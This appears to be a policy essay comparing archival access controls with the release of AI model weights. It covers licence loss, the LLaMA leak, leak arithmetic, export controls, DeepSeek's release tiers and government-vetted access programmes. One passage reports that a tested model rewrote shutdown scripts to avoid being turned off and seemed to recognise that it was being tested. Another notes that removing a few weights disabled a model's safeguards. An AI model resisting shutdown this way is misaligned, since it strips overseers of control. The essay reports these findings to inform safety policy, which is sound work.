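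Restrictions also disappear as people adapt one another's models. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) traced the family tree of 880,057 models and found that half of the models derived directly from Gemma had lost their licence information. Of all the models it analysed, 55 per cent had at least one compliance risk or conflict. Most of these problems came from poor record-keeping, but some models were labelled with the wrong licence, such as a derivative of Llama 3 marked as Apache. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of models to the next.

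In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, and kept the programs that ran one. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it was more permissive. When a model had a specialised machine-learning licence, only 0.4 per cent of the applications had a licence of that kind.

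The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on one legal judgement. Jewitt and colleagues read machine-learning licences as requiring every application to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules instead, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent under one and 3.2 per cent under the other. They rightly argue that those rules overlook restrictions on use. But if a program contains only the model's name and fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, its author arguably distributes no weights and can license the code as they like. The figure is therefore better evidence that later users never see the restrictions than that a third of applications break the law.

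Most of the licence conflicts seem to result from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that found a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the applications in conflict. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one conflict in 52 per cent of the supply chains behind software built on language models. In the most common conflict between a program and a model, one had no licence and the other had an Apache licence, a mismatch that has little to do with dangerous uses.

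None of these studies measured how often people use a model in ways its licence forbids. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats a dropped RAIL licence as a sign of risk, not a proven violation. Direct evidence would be hard to collect because a downloaded model can run on a private computer without leaving a record its developer could inspect.

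### The first LLaMA

Meta's release of its first LLaMA models was closer to an archive's licensed download. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta considered requests case by case from researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and companies. The procedure resembled the UK Data Service's for Special Licence files, but Meta had no comparable system of named premises, audits and destruction forms.

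About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page to save the company bandwidth. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to take down.

Meta kept accepting applications and asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the files already on people's computers. By mid-March a programmer had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Stanford researchers had also fine-tuned LLaMA on examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to make a small chatbot, Alpaca.

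Meta doesn't seem to have publicly identified or sued whoever leaked the weights. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It had business reasons to do this, so the leak may not have caused the change. The episode is good evidence that approving each user does not keep a popular model contained. It is a poor guide to how harmful such a leak can be, because LLaMA was far less capable than current models.

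### Why archival penalties work on researchers

The UK Data Service has penalties that Meta lacked. It can suspend a user who breaks the licence, temporarily or permanently, and it can withdraw access from the user's whole organisation. For controlled data, the penalties can also include the loss of grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a major public funder, and the organisation's suspension from all UKRI data services. Users who know of someone else's breach and don't report it are also in breach.

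These penalties work because researchers are identifiable, have employers and need future access for their careers. An economist who posted a Special Licence file online could lose access to the data she needs for her next three papers, and her colleagues could lose access too. Her university therefore has a reason to train and monitor her. The archive seldom needs to go to court because it can refuse her further access.

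A developer cannot complain to the employer of an anonymous user who opened a Hugging Face account with a throwaway email address. If the developer closes the account, the user can open another, but may not need to because the downloaded weights keep working. Labour economists have more to lose from a ban because they want next year's survey as well as this year's.

A developer could imitate the archive by lending weights only to organisations that countersign the licence, and by offering its next model only to those that kept to the terms. That would probably work for universities and established companies. But it would exclude many of the independent programmers who adapt open-weight models today, and would not deter a hacker who stole a licensee's copy.

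### The arithmetic of many copies

Suppose each of *n* licensees has the same probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, and that their leaks are independent. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses a *p* of 0.5 per cent, which is an illustration and not an estimate. It also gives the chance over five years, because licensees usually keep their copies for longer than a year.

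| Licensees | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

Each licensee in this example is fairly trustworthy, leaking on average once in 200 years. A thousand such licensees would still almost certainly produce a leak within a year. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 5 per cent, each of the 1,000 would have to leak less than about once in 20,000 years.

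Treating leaks as independent is a simplification, because licensees may use the same software or rent servers from the same cloud company, and a single flaw could then expose many copies at once. If the average risk per licensee stays the same, shared causes lower the chance of at least one leak, because leaks come in clusters. If half of each licensee's risk came from a flaw common to them all, the yearly chance of at least one leak would fall from 39 to 22 per cent for 100 licensees, but only from 99 to 92 per cent for 1,000.

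Licensees also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights. Suppose 99 of 100 have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and one careless laboratory has a risk of 40 per cent. The average is still about 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak in a year rises to 46 per cent. Without that laboratory, it would be 9 per cent. A developer should therefore spend much of its effort on finding the licensee most likely to leak.

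The number of licensees may also affect *p*. A developer with a thousand applications has less time to check each one, and a licensee who is one of a thousand may feel safer from detection.

### One leaked survey, one leaked model

A leak rate of 0.5 per cent among the safeguarded copies that users obtained from the UK Data Service's main collection in 2022–23 would mean about 370 leaks. This would be a serious failure, but most of the files would probably go no further than an unauthorised laptop. Anyone who found the farrier's row would still have to link it to her name. The harm would depend mainly on how many files leaked, what was in them and who found them.

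With a popular model, the first public leak causes most of the harm, because many people want the file and will share copies. The 1,000 licensees in the example would average five leaks a year, but the four after the first would add little harm. The people harmed may be strangers anywhere in the world, and any safeguards trained into the model may not last. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 per cent of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

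An archive can reasonably plan around the average harm from leaks, but a developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous should plan around the chance of even one leak. There are exceptions in both cases. A single leak of a survey file about a small and vulnerable group could do lasting harm. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, and a leak adds little danger if similar models are already open.

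### Marking and locking the copies

A developer could give each licensee a slightly different version of the weights, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the licensee who received it. This fingerprinting would restore some of the deterrence that archives get from knowing their users. It deters only licensees who have something to lose, and it cannot recover a leaked copy. If the weights were stolen from a licensee, the fingerprint may identify the licensee instead of the thief. Two licensees who compared their copies could find the differences and obscure them, and further training might also obscure them by accident.

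Researchers also use fingerprints to trace which model another came from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* uses them to recover missing metadata, which could show that a model labelled Apache descends from one with a RAIL licence. That would help a host such as Hugging Face correct its labels, but it would still have to decide what to do about the dropped RAIL terms.

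Secured hardware would make a leak less likely. The licensee would receive encrypted weights that only an approved processor could unlock, using a secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's evaluation pilot. The licensee could run the model in its own building but not copy the usable weights. If the processor had to renew its key every month, the developer could also end access by refusing to renew it, which an ordinary licence cannot do. If secured hardware cut *p* to a tenth of its value, 100 licensees would carry about the same total risk of a leak as ten do with ordinary copies.

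The drawback is that the licensee has the machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted keys from several supposedly secure processors, and a state could afford to do the same. The hardware also limits users, because a researcher who wanted to alter the weights would need tools that the developer had approved. The arrangement is then a secure environment on the user's premises rather than a licensed download.

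Security standards for weights aim to make theft harder, whoever holds the copy. The best-known scheme, which the RAND Corporation published in 2024, has five levels, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. These standards suit a developer with one or two data centres better than a group of licensees, since a thief can target the least secure licensee. The screen locks and updated antivirus software that the UK Data Service requires for Special Licence files would stop a curious colleague but not a state. Few university departments could afford much stronger security. A developer that insisted on a high level would therefore have few licensees, which would itself reduce the risk of theft.

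### Where export controls can still work

An export control, unlike a licence, can bind people who never agreed to it. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule also set strict security conditions for storing such weights abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

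The rule did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models weaker than the best open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption because it left most open AI development outside the controls. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that it does not enforce the control on weights. (In June 2026 the department took the novel step of treating access to a hosted model as an export.)

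Exempting published weights from export rules creates a problem for developers who license their downloads. According to the French consultancy inno3, American export rules in principle exempt a model only if it is complete, freely accessible and has no prior access control. A developer that checked its users might therefore need an export licence, while one that let anybody download the same weights would not. If the government restores a control on weights, it should avoid rewarding developers for removing access checks.

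Khawam (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoint is probably before publication, while the weights are on a few known servers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observes that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". Weights would roughly meet that condition if a few licensees kept them on secured hardware, but not if a thousand people had ordinary copies.

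After a model's weights are published, a government can still put pressure on companies that host the model. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through these companies. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving weights away to sell the technology around them and make users dependent on it. A government can regulate these sales more easily than copies of a file. The United States could, for example, restrict trade with the developers or make companies that host their models legally liable. This could make a model harder to find and use in America, but it would have less effect on hosts in other countries and none on someone who already had the weights and suitable hardware.

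Controls on open models would also require developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse, as Just Security points out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that many people think a ban would be unenforceable, but argues that safety reviews are ineffective if developers can publish models that fail them. That argument is much stronger for unpublished models, because the government can deal with an identifiable developer that has something to lose.

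A rule against publishing weights might, however, conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends that any government licensing system include First Amendment protections.

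## When should weights become downloadable, and should restrictions expire?

A developer that decides against publishing a model today can still publish it next year. Archives close many records for a fixed period rather than permanently, so a reader who finds a file closed can often look up when it will open.

### How archival restrictions run out

British government departments send the records they have chosen to preserve to the National Archives, which opens most of them to readers. Departments used to have 30 years to do this, but a 2010 law gradually cut the period to 20. Census returns stay closed for longer, 100 years in Britain and 72 in the United States, because they describe everybody. The 1921 census of England and Wales and the 1950 US census therefore both opened in 2022. If the Welsh farrier filled in a form for the 2021 census, the public should be able to read it in 2122.

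An embargo delays a single item. For example, a doctoral student who wants to turn a thesis into a book may ask the university to keep the thesis offline for two years. Some journals have a moving wall, which applies the same delay to every issue. With a three-year wall, the issues from 2022 open in 2026 and those from 2023 open in 2027.

These restrictions can expire because the reasons for them stop applying. The people in a census die, and copyright in a British book usually ends 70 years after the author's death. A plan for moving troops in 1956 is no use to an enemy now, and a publisher earns little from a journal issue that is three years old. Archivists can set an expiry date in advance because they know roughly how long the reason will last.

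Under rules President Obama set in 2009, most classified American records lose their protection automatically after 25 years. Agencies can keep certain kinds closed for longer, but after 50 years only two standard exceptions remain: the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A bomb design remains usable long after a source has died. The reasons for withholding model weights also last for different lengths of time. The commercial reason fades within months, but an ability to help someone make a pathogen may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

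An archive can also close a file again. In 2018 the National Archives withdrew files on Britain's early nuclear weapons that readers had been able to order for years. Anyone who had photographed the pages kept the photographs, but new readers could no longer see the files. A developer that made its weights downloadable too early could not cut off new users in this way.

### GPT-2 and the missing schedule

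OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is still the best-known attempt to release weights gradually. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest to write fake news and spam. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers on ways to detect generated text, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

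In August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model the same size as the largest GPT-2, so a determined user had to wait six months for such a model instead of nine. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's delay did any good, because the lack of misuse might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that the model was never very dangerous.

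In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, which in archival terms is a review date rather than an opening date. OpenAI never did the same for GPT-3.

No major developer seems to open its older models on a fixed schedule. The closest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year and predicted that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but he did not set a rule for all xAI models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists. It did not promise to publish them, so they resemble a closed archival deposit with no opening date.

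*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight releases since 2023, and every model listed up to the end of 2025 was new when its developer published it. The timeline would probably leave out an old model that a company opened without much notice, so it doesn't prove that nobody does this. But it fits the general pattern, in which developers decide at launch whether to open a model and seldom reconsider. Developers can also be late to release weights they have promised. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its ranking of leading models for weights that a developer has promised but not shipped.

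### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It gives no dates, but it includes a rule for deciding which tier the next model belongs in, which the industry has mostly lacked.

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and ignores its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model that is mediocre on average may still lead in chemistry.

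DeepSeek also treats hosted access and open weights as separate channels, and approval for one does not carry over to the other (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A hosted model's filters run on DeepSeek's servers and do not come with the weights, so the company tests every candidate for open release without them.

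The results place the model in one of three levels for each risk area.

| Level | How capable the model is in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without service safeguards, and consideration of a staged release; approval from the company's ethics committee |
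| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval from the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a limit the company has decided not to cross. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company does not go ahead, and it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

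L3 is therefore a strong presumption against release, not a ban. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how strong the presumption is in practice. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and that it has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. The company does promise to give its reasons for each release in a document accompanying the model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights and wants to preserve their value while managing the risks.

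A recent test suggests that the lowest level, L1, can include models that resist being shut down. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate its V4 Pro 0813 model independently. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and hosted models in all the areas tested. The model would therefore probably count as L1 in every area. But when tested without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails.

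Concordia AI advises caution about that result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The gap between the two figures is still a good argument for testing without guardrails, and it shows that a model with a low level is not necessarily safe. The levels compare what models can do, so the ordinary safety assessment has to catch any dangerous tendency in an L1 model, and DeepSeek's published requirements are least specific about that assessment.

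Because the levels compare a model with others, a model's level can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose DeepSeek withholds an L3 model in January, and in June another company publishes the weights of a stronger one. If DeepSeek graded its model again, it would now be L1. This resembles an archive's moving wall, except that the change depends on competitors' releases instead of the calendar. One developer's release can lower the level of everyone else's models, whereas an archive that opens its census doesn't make other censuses open early.

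### The marginal-risk argument

The levels depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that this is the right measure, and that most research on misuse had not actually measured it. As an argument for publishing a particular model, it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer should count only the harm that would not have happened without its release.
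2. People who want to misuse the model can already download another one that is about as useful to them.
3. The release will therefore add little harm.
4. It will also bring benefits, such as research, lower prices and the ability to keep sensitive records in the building, and these outweigh a small amount of added harm.
5. The developer should therefore publish the weights.

The claim that a substitute exists needs the most evidence. A hosted model is only a partial substitute, because its owner can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. DeepSeek's levels therefore treat hosted and open-weight models differently. A model that is no better than the leading hosted models is L3, however many people have accounts for those models, and it can be L1 only if a stronger open-weight model exists.

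"About as useful" can also hide a large difference. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. A successor might score only a few points higher yet be able to carry out the whole attack alone, which would matter a lot to someone with no technical skill. Evaluators should therefore compare average scores and also check whether a new model completes any harmful task that existing models fail.

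### How long before an equal appears

If there is no substitute yet, a developer may argue that one will appear soon anyway. How soon depends on how far open-weight models are behind hosted ones, and estimates of that gap differ.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that hosted models had reached earlier. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI has published a general estimate of the lag and one for cybersecurity.

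| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, as Mozilla reports it | A general index of capabilities | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

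A lag of a few months can mean a considerable gap in ability. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that hosted models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means a difference in task length of a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best hosted model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can do a task of about seven hours.

Open-weight models were also improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, they would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is shaky because Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with each cycle of releases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because an old test can no longer measure how far ahead the leading models are once they score close to the maximum.

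The lag for cybersecurity is about twice Raschka's overall figure for the best open-weight model. A developer that relied on the overall figure might publish a model that was good at hacking because it expected an equally capable open-weight model in three months, when the wait would be closer to six. This supports DeepSeek's decision to grade each risk area separately. The lag in biology could differ from both, and developers would need to measure it before relying on it.

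### Many small steps

Even if each release adds little, the total may be large. DeepSeek can publish an L1 model without raising the limit, because by definition a stronger one is already available. But an L2 release may become the strongest open-weight model, and then every other developer can publish anything slightly weaker as L1. If another company publishes something slightly stronger, that model becomes the new reference.

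Suppose an amateur with the best open-weight model has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out some attack, and each new release raises this chance by a tenth of its current value. The first release adds only 0.2 percentage points. After *n* releases the chance is 2% × 1.1ⁿ, so with one release a month it would reach nearly 20 per cent in two years, although no single release would have added as much as two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever each developer compares its model with the latest release and nobody looks at the total.

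DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this. According to 程, the company records each risk's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The red lines should also help, because they are meant to stay fixed when competitors publish stronger models.

But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If another company published a model far over one of the lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1, and DeepSeek could release it without that analysis. This second model could still add risk, because it may run on cheaper hardware, be easier to adapt or remain available if websites remove the first one. Someone who accepts the marginal-risk argument might overlook this, since the harm is already possible.

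A developer could reduce the problem by also comparing each candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of two years earlier. It could still publish, but it would see how much the risk had risen since then.

### Old weights and new tools

A restriction that expires on a set date rests on the assumption that the risk falls in the meantime. For weights this may be wrong, because people find new ways to use them even though the numbers in the file do not change. A programmer can connect an old model to a search engine or to software that lets it run commands. Researchers can train it further on data that did not exist when its developer tested it, or on answers from a newer hosted model, and this training may remove any safeguards built into the weights. Better chips make all of this cheaper.

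Archives have had a mild version of this problem, for example when NIH restricted genetic summaries that it had considered safe.

For most abilities, opening an old model adds little risk, because people with new tools and better chips would use them with the best open-weight model available, which would probably be newer. The risk is greater if the old model is still the best at something dangerous, which could happen if later developers filter their training data. A model trained before the filtering, on everything its developer could find about viruses, might stay ahead of its successors in that subject for years. Before opening an old model, a developer should therefore test it again in each risk area, with the tools people have by then.

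Supporters of delay also argue that it gives defenders time. If a hosted model can find weaknesses in software, its maintainers can use the model to find and repair them before attackers get the weights. Open weights help defenders too, as DeepSeek notes in its policy, because security teams can run a model on their own machines and build tools with it. But it still matters that defenders get access first, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, while maintainers have to find and repair all of them and then wait for users to install the repairs.

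### Release at once, or after six months

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that is as good as the leading hosted models at finding weaknesses in software. It would be L3 for cyberattacks in DeepSeek's system. Attackers could use it to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs. The developer gives the maintainers of those programs hosted access, and every two months they repair half of the remaining flaws. After *t* months, 1,000 × (½)^(t/2) flaws are left.

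The last column in the table shows a less optimistic case, in which a fifth of the flaws are in old products that nobody will ever repair. All the figures are illustrative.

| When attackers can first download such a model | Flaws left | Flaws left if a fifth are never repaired |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After three months | About 350 | About 480 |
| After six months | 125 | 300 |

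If the developer publishes the weights at once, attackers and maintainers get the model on the same day, with all 1,000 flaws unfixed. If it waits six months, 125 flaws remain when attackers get the model, or 300 on the less optimistic assumption. The delay helps only because the maintainers have the model in the meantime. If the developer kept the weights and offered nobody access, the maintainers would benefit only from what they could do with other companies' models.

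In the middle row, a competitor publishes an equally good model in April, so the developer's last three months of waiting achieve very little because attackers can use the other model. The lag in the relevant risk area is therefore a rough guide to the longest delay worth having. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, so nearly all of a six-month wait would be useful. If the lag were only three months, as it is overall by Raschka's measure, about half of the wait would be useful.

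Waiting also has drawbacks. A hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside server would have to do without the model until July. By then it could probably download something better for most purposes, so it would benefit little. A late release would most help people who need this particular model, such as researchers who want to repeat an experiment or find out why the model behaved as it did. They are much like the readers of an archive, and a six-month wait probably matters less to them than knowing that the weights will eventually be available.

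The calculation would be very different if the model were L3 for biological risks. Nobody can patch the human body like software, and developing and distributing a vaccine against an unknown pathogen would usually take longer than six months. Governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders, but it would be rash to assume they would finish by July.

A fixed opening date therefore suits software weaknesses better than pathogens. For most models, a developer could announce a review date when it first offers hosted access, and publish the weights on that date unless new tests find a serious risk in a named area. If the tests find one, the developer should explain the delay and set another date, perhaps six months later. Outsiders could then hold the developer to its commitment, which they cannot do when a company says only that it may open a model eventually. For a model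 that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a better precedent is the American rule on weapon designs, which may stay restricted even after 50 years.

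## Who should decide who gets access?

The UK Data Service is usually an intermediary between a dataset's owners and the people who want to use it, and it has little to gain from approving one economist over another. An AI developer, by contrast, owns the weights, sets the access tier, picks the users and may compete with them. If a start-up that sells software for finding security flaws asks for early access to a model that is very good at finding them, the developer's staff have to judge whether to trust a company whose product may compete with their own.

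### How a data access committee reviews a request

Archives that hold sensitive records often leave decisions about access to a data access committee, which reviews requests under rules known in advance. NIH runs several for its genetic database, dbGaP. The institution that deposits a dataset records what the participants agreed to, for instance research on any disease or on heart disease only. Researchers who want the data describe their project, list the datasets they need and get a senior official at their institution to co-sign the request.

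The committee then compares the project with the permission that came with the data. If the participants agreed only to heart research, the committee could allow a study of heart failure but not one of alcoholism, however good the science. It can approve the request, ask for changes or refuse it, and should give its reasons. Members who work or compete with the applicant should step aside.

Published criteria let applicants judge their chances before they apply and show afterwards that a committee has ignored its own rules. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the accreditation of researchers who use official data, also publishes lists of the people and projects it has accredited. An appeal lets someone else correct a mistake, though Bloomfield and colleagues found that appealing against decisions by NIH's committees can be difficult or impossible.

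Appeals matter because, when malicious applicants are rare, most appeals will come from people the reviewers should have approved. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for access to something dangerous and ten of them mean harm. If the reviewers refuse nine of those ten and only 5 per cent of the honest applicants, they still refuse about 500 honest people, who make up 98 per cent of all refusals.

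Committees are not always neutral. Some research groups decide on requests for data they collected themselves, and they may not want to help a competitor publish first. Archives usually handle this conflict of interest, which is milder than the AI developer's, by giving the decision to someone else.

### From Glasswing to government lists

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave a handful of organisations access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could start repairing flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI ran a comparable programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. The two companies chose the members themselves and often included major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

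Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic did not list them, though SecurityWeek found that several, including BT and Hitachi, had announced their membership. Outsiders could not tell whom Anthropic had turned down, or why.

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly gives no authority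 for compulsory licensing.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version of the same model without some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this capable. On 10 June Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

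On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both versions and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a disagreement over a possible jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

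Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Hours afterwards, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes some sense if officials cared more about who used a model than about what it would refuse to do, since they can vet a short list of American organisations but not the general public.

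On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Nine days later CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House was now dictating which companies could use new frontier models before their general release. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) takes the report to mean that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed government approval.

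The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Officials can influence the list of early users without formally approving a release, and a company whose competitor has just lost its two newest models may treat a request as an order. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for a general policy, but OpenAI publicly confirmed that it had limited Sol at the government's request.

### A review with unpublished rules

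The administration finished its framework on 1 August and did not publish it. Only companies taking part in the process would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how officials showed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

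Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open-weight models were exempt from the plan. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the exemption applies to models made by American companies. Chinese developers were never likely to volunteer for an American review, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework the wrong tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

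The exemption gives the least review to the one kind of release that nobody can withdraw, which would puzzle an archivist. It can be defended while open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, because they then add little risk beyond what hosted models already pose, but it apparently does not depend on that lag. An American developer with a model as good as the leading hosted ones could in principle avoid the review by releasing the weights, though few companies would want to give away their best product.

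On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench them and give them undue influence over their regulator.

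Tech Policy Press suggests a workable compromise in which officials keep their tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. Test makers do something similar when they publish a scoring method and keep the questions private.

Meanwhile, companies were trying to join the trusted partners. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that gets a model weeks early can repair its own systems first, but it can also build products before its competitors.

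The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists through its trusted-access programmes. As far as outsiders can tell, developers still run these programmes, and the government has a say in who gets access first, under rules that most applicants cannot read.

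### NTI's checks for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) shows what published rules could look like. It bases the evidence a user must provide on the tool's risk. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

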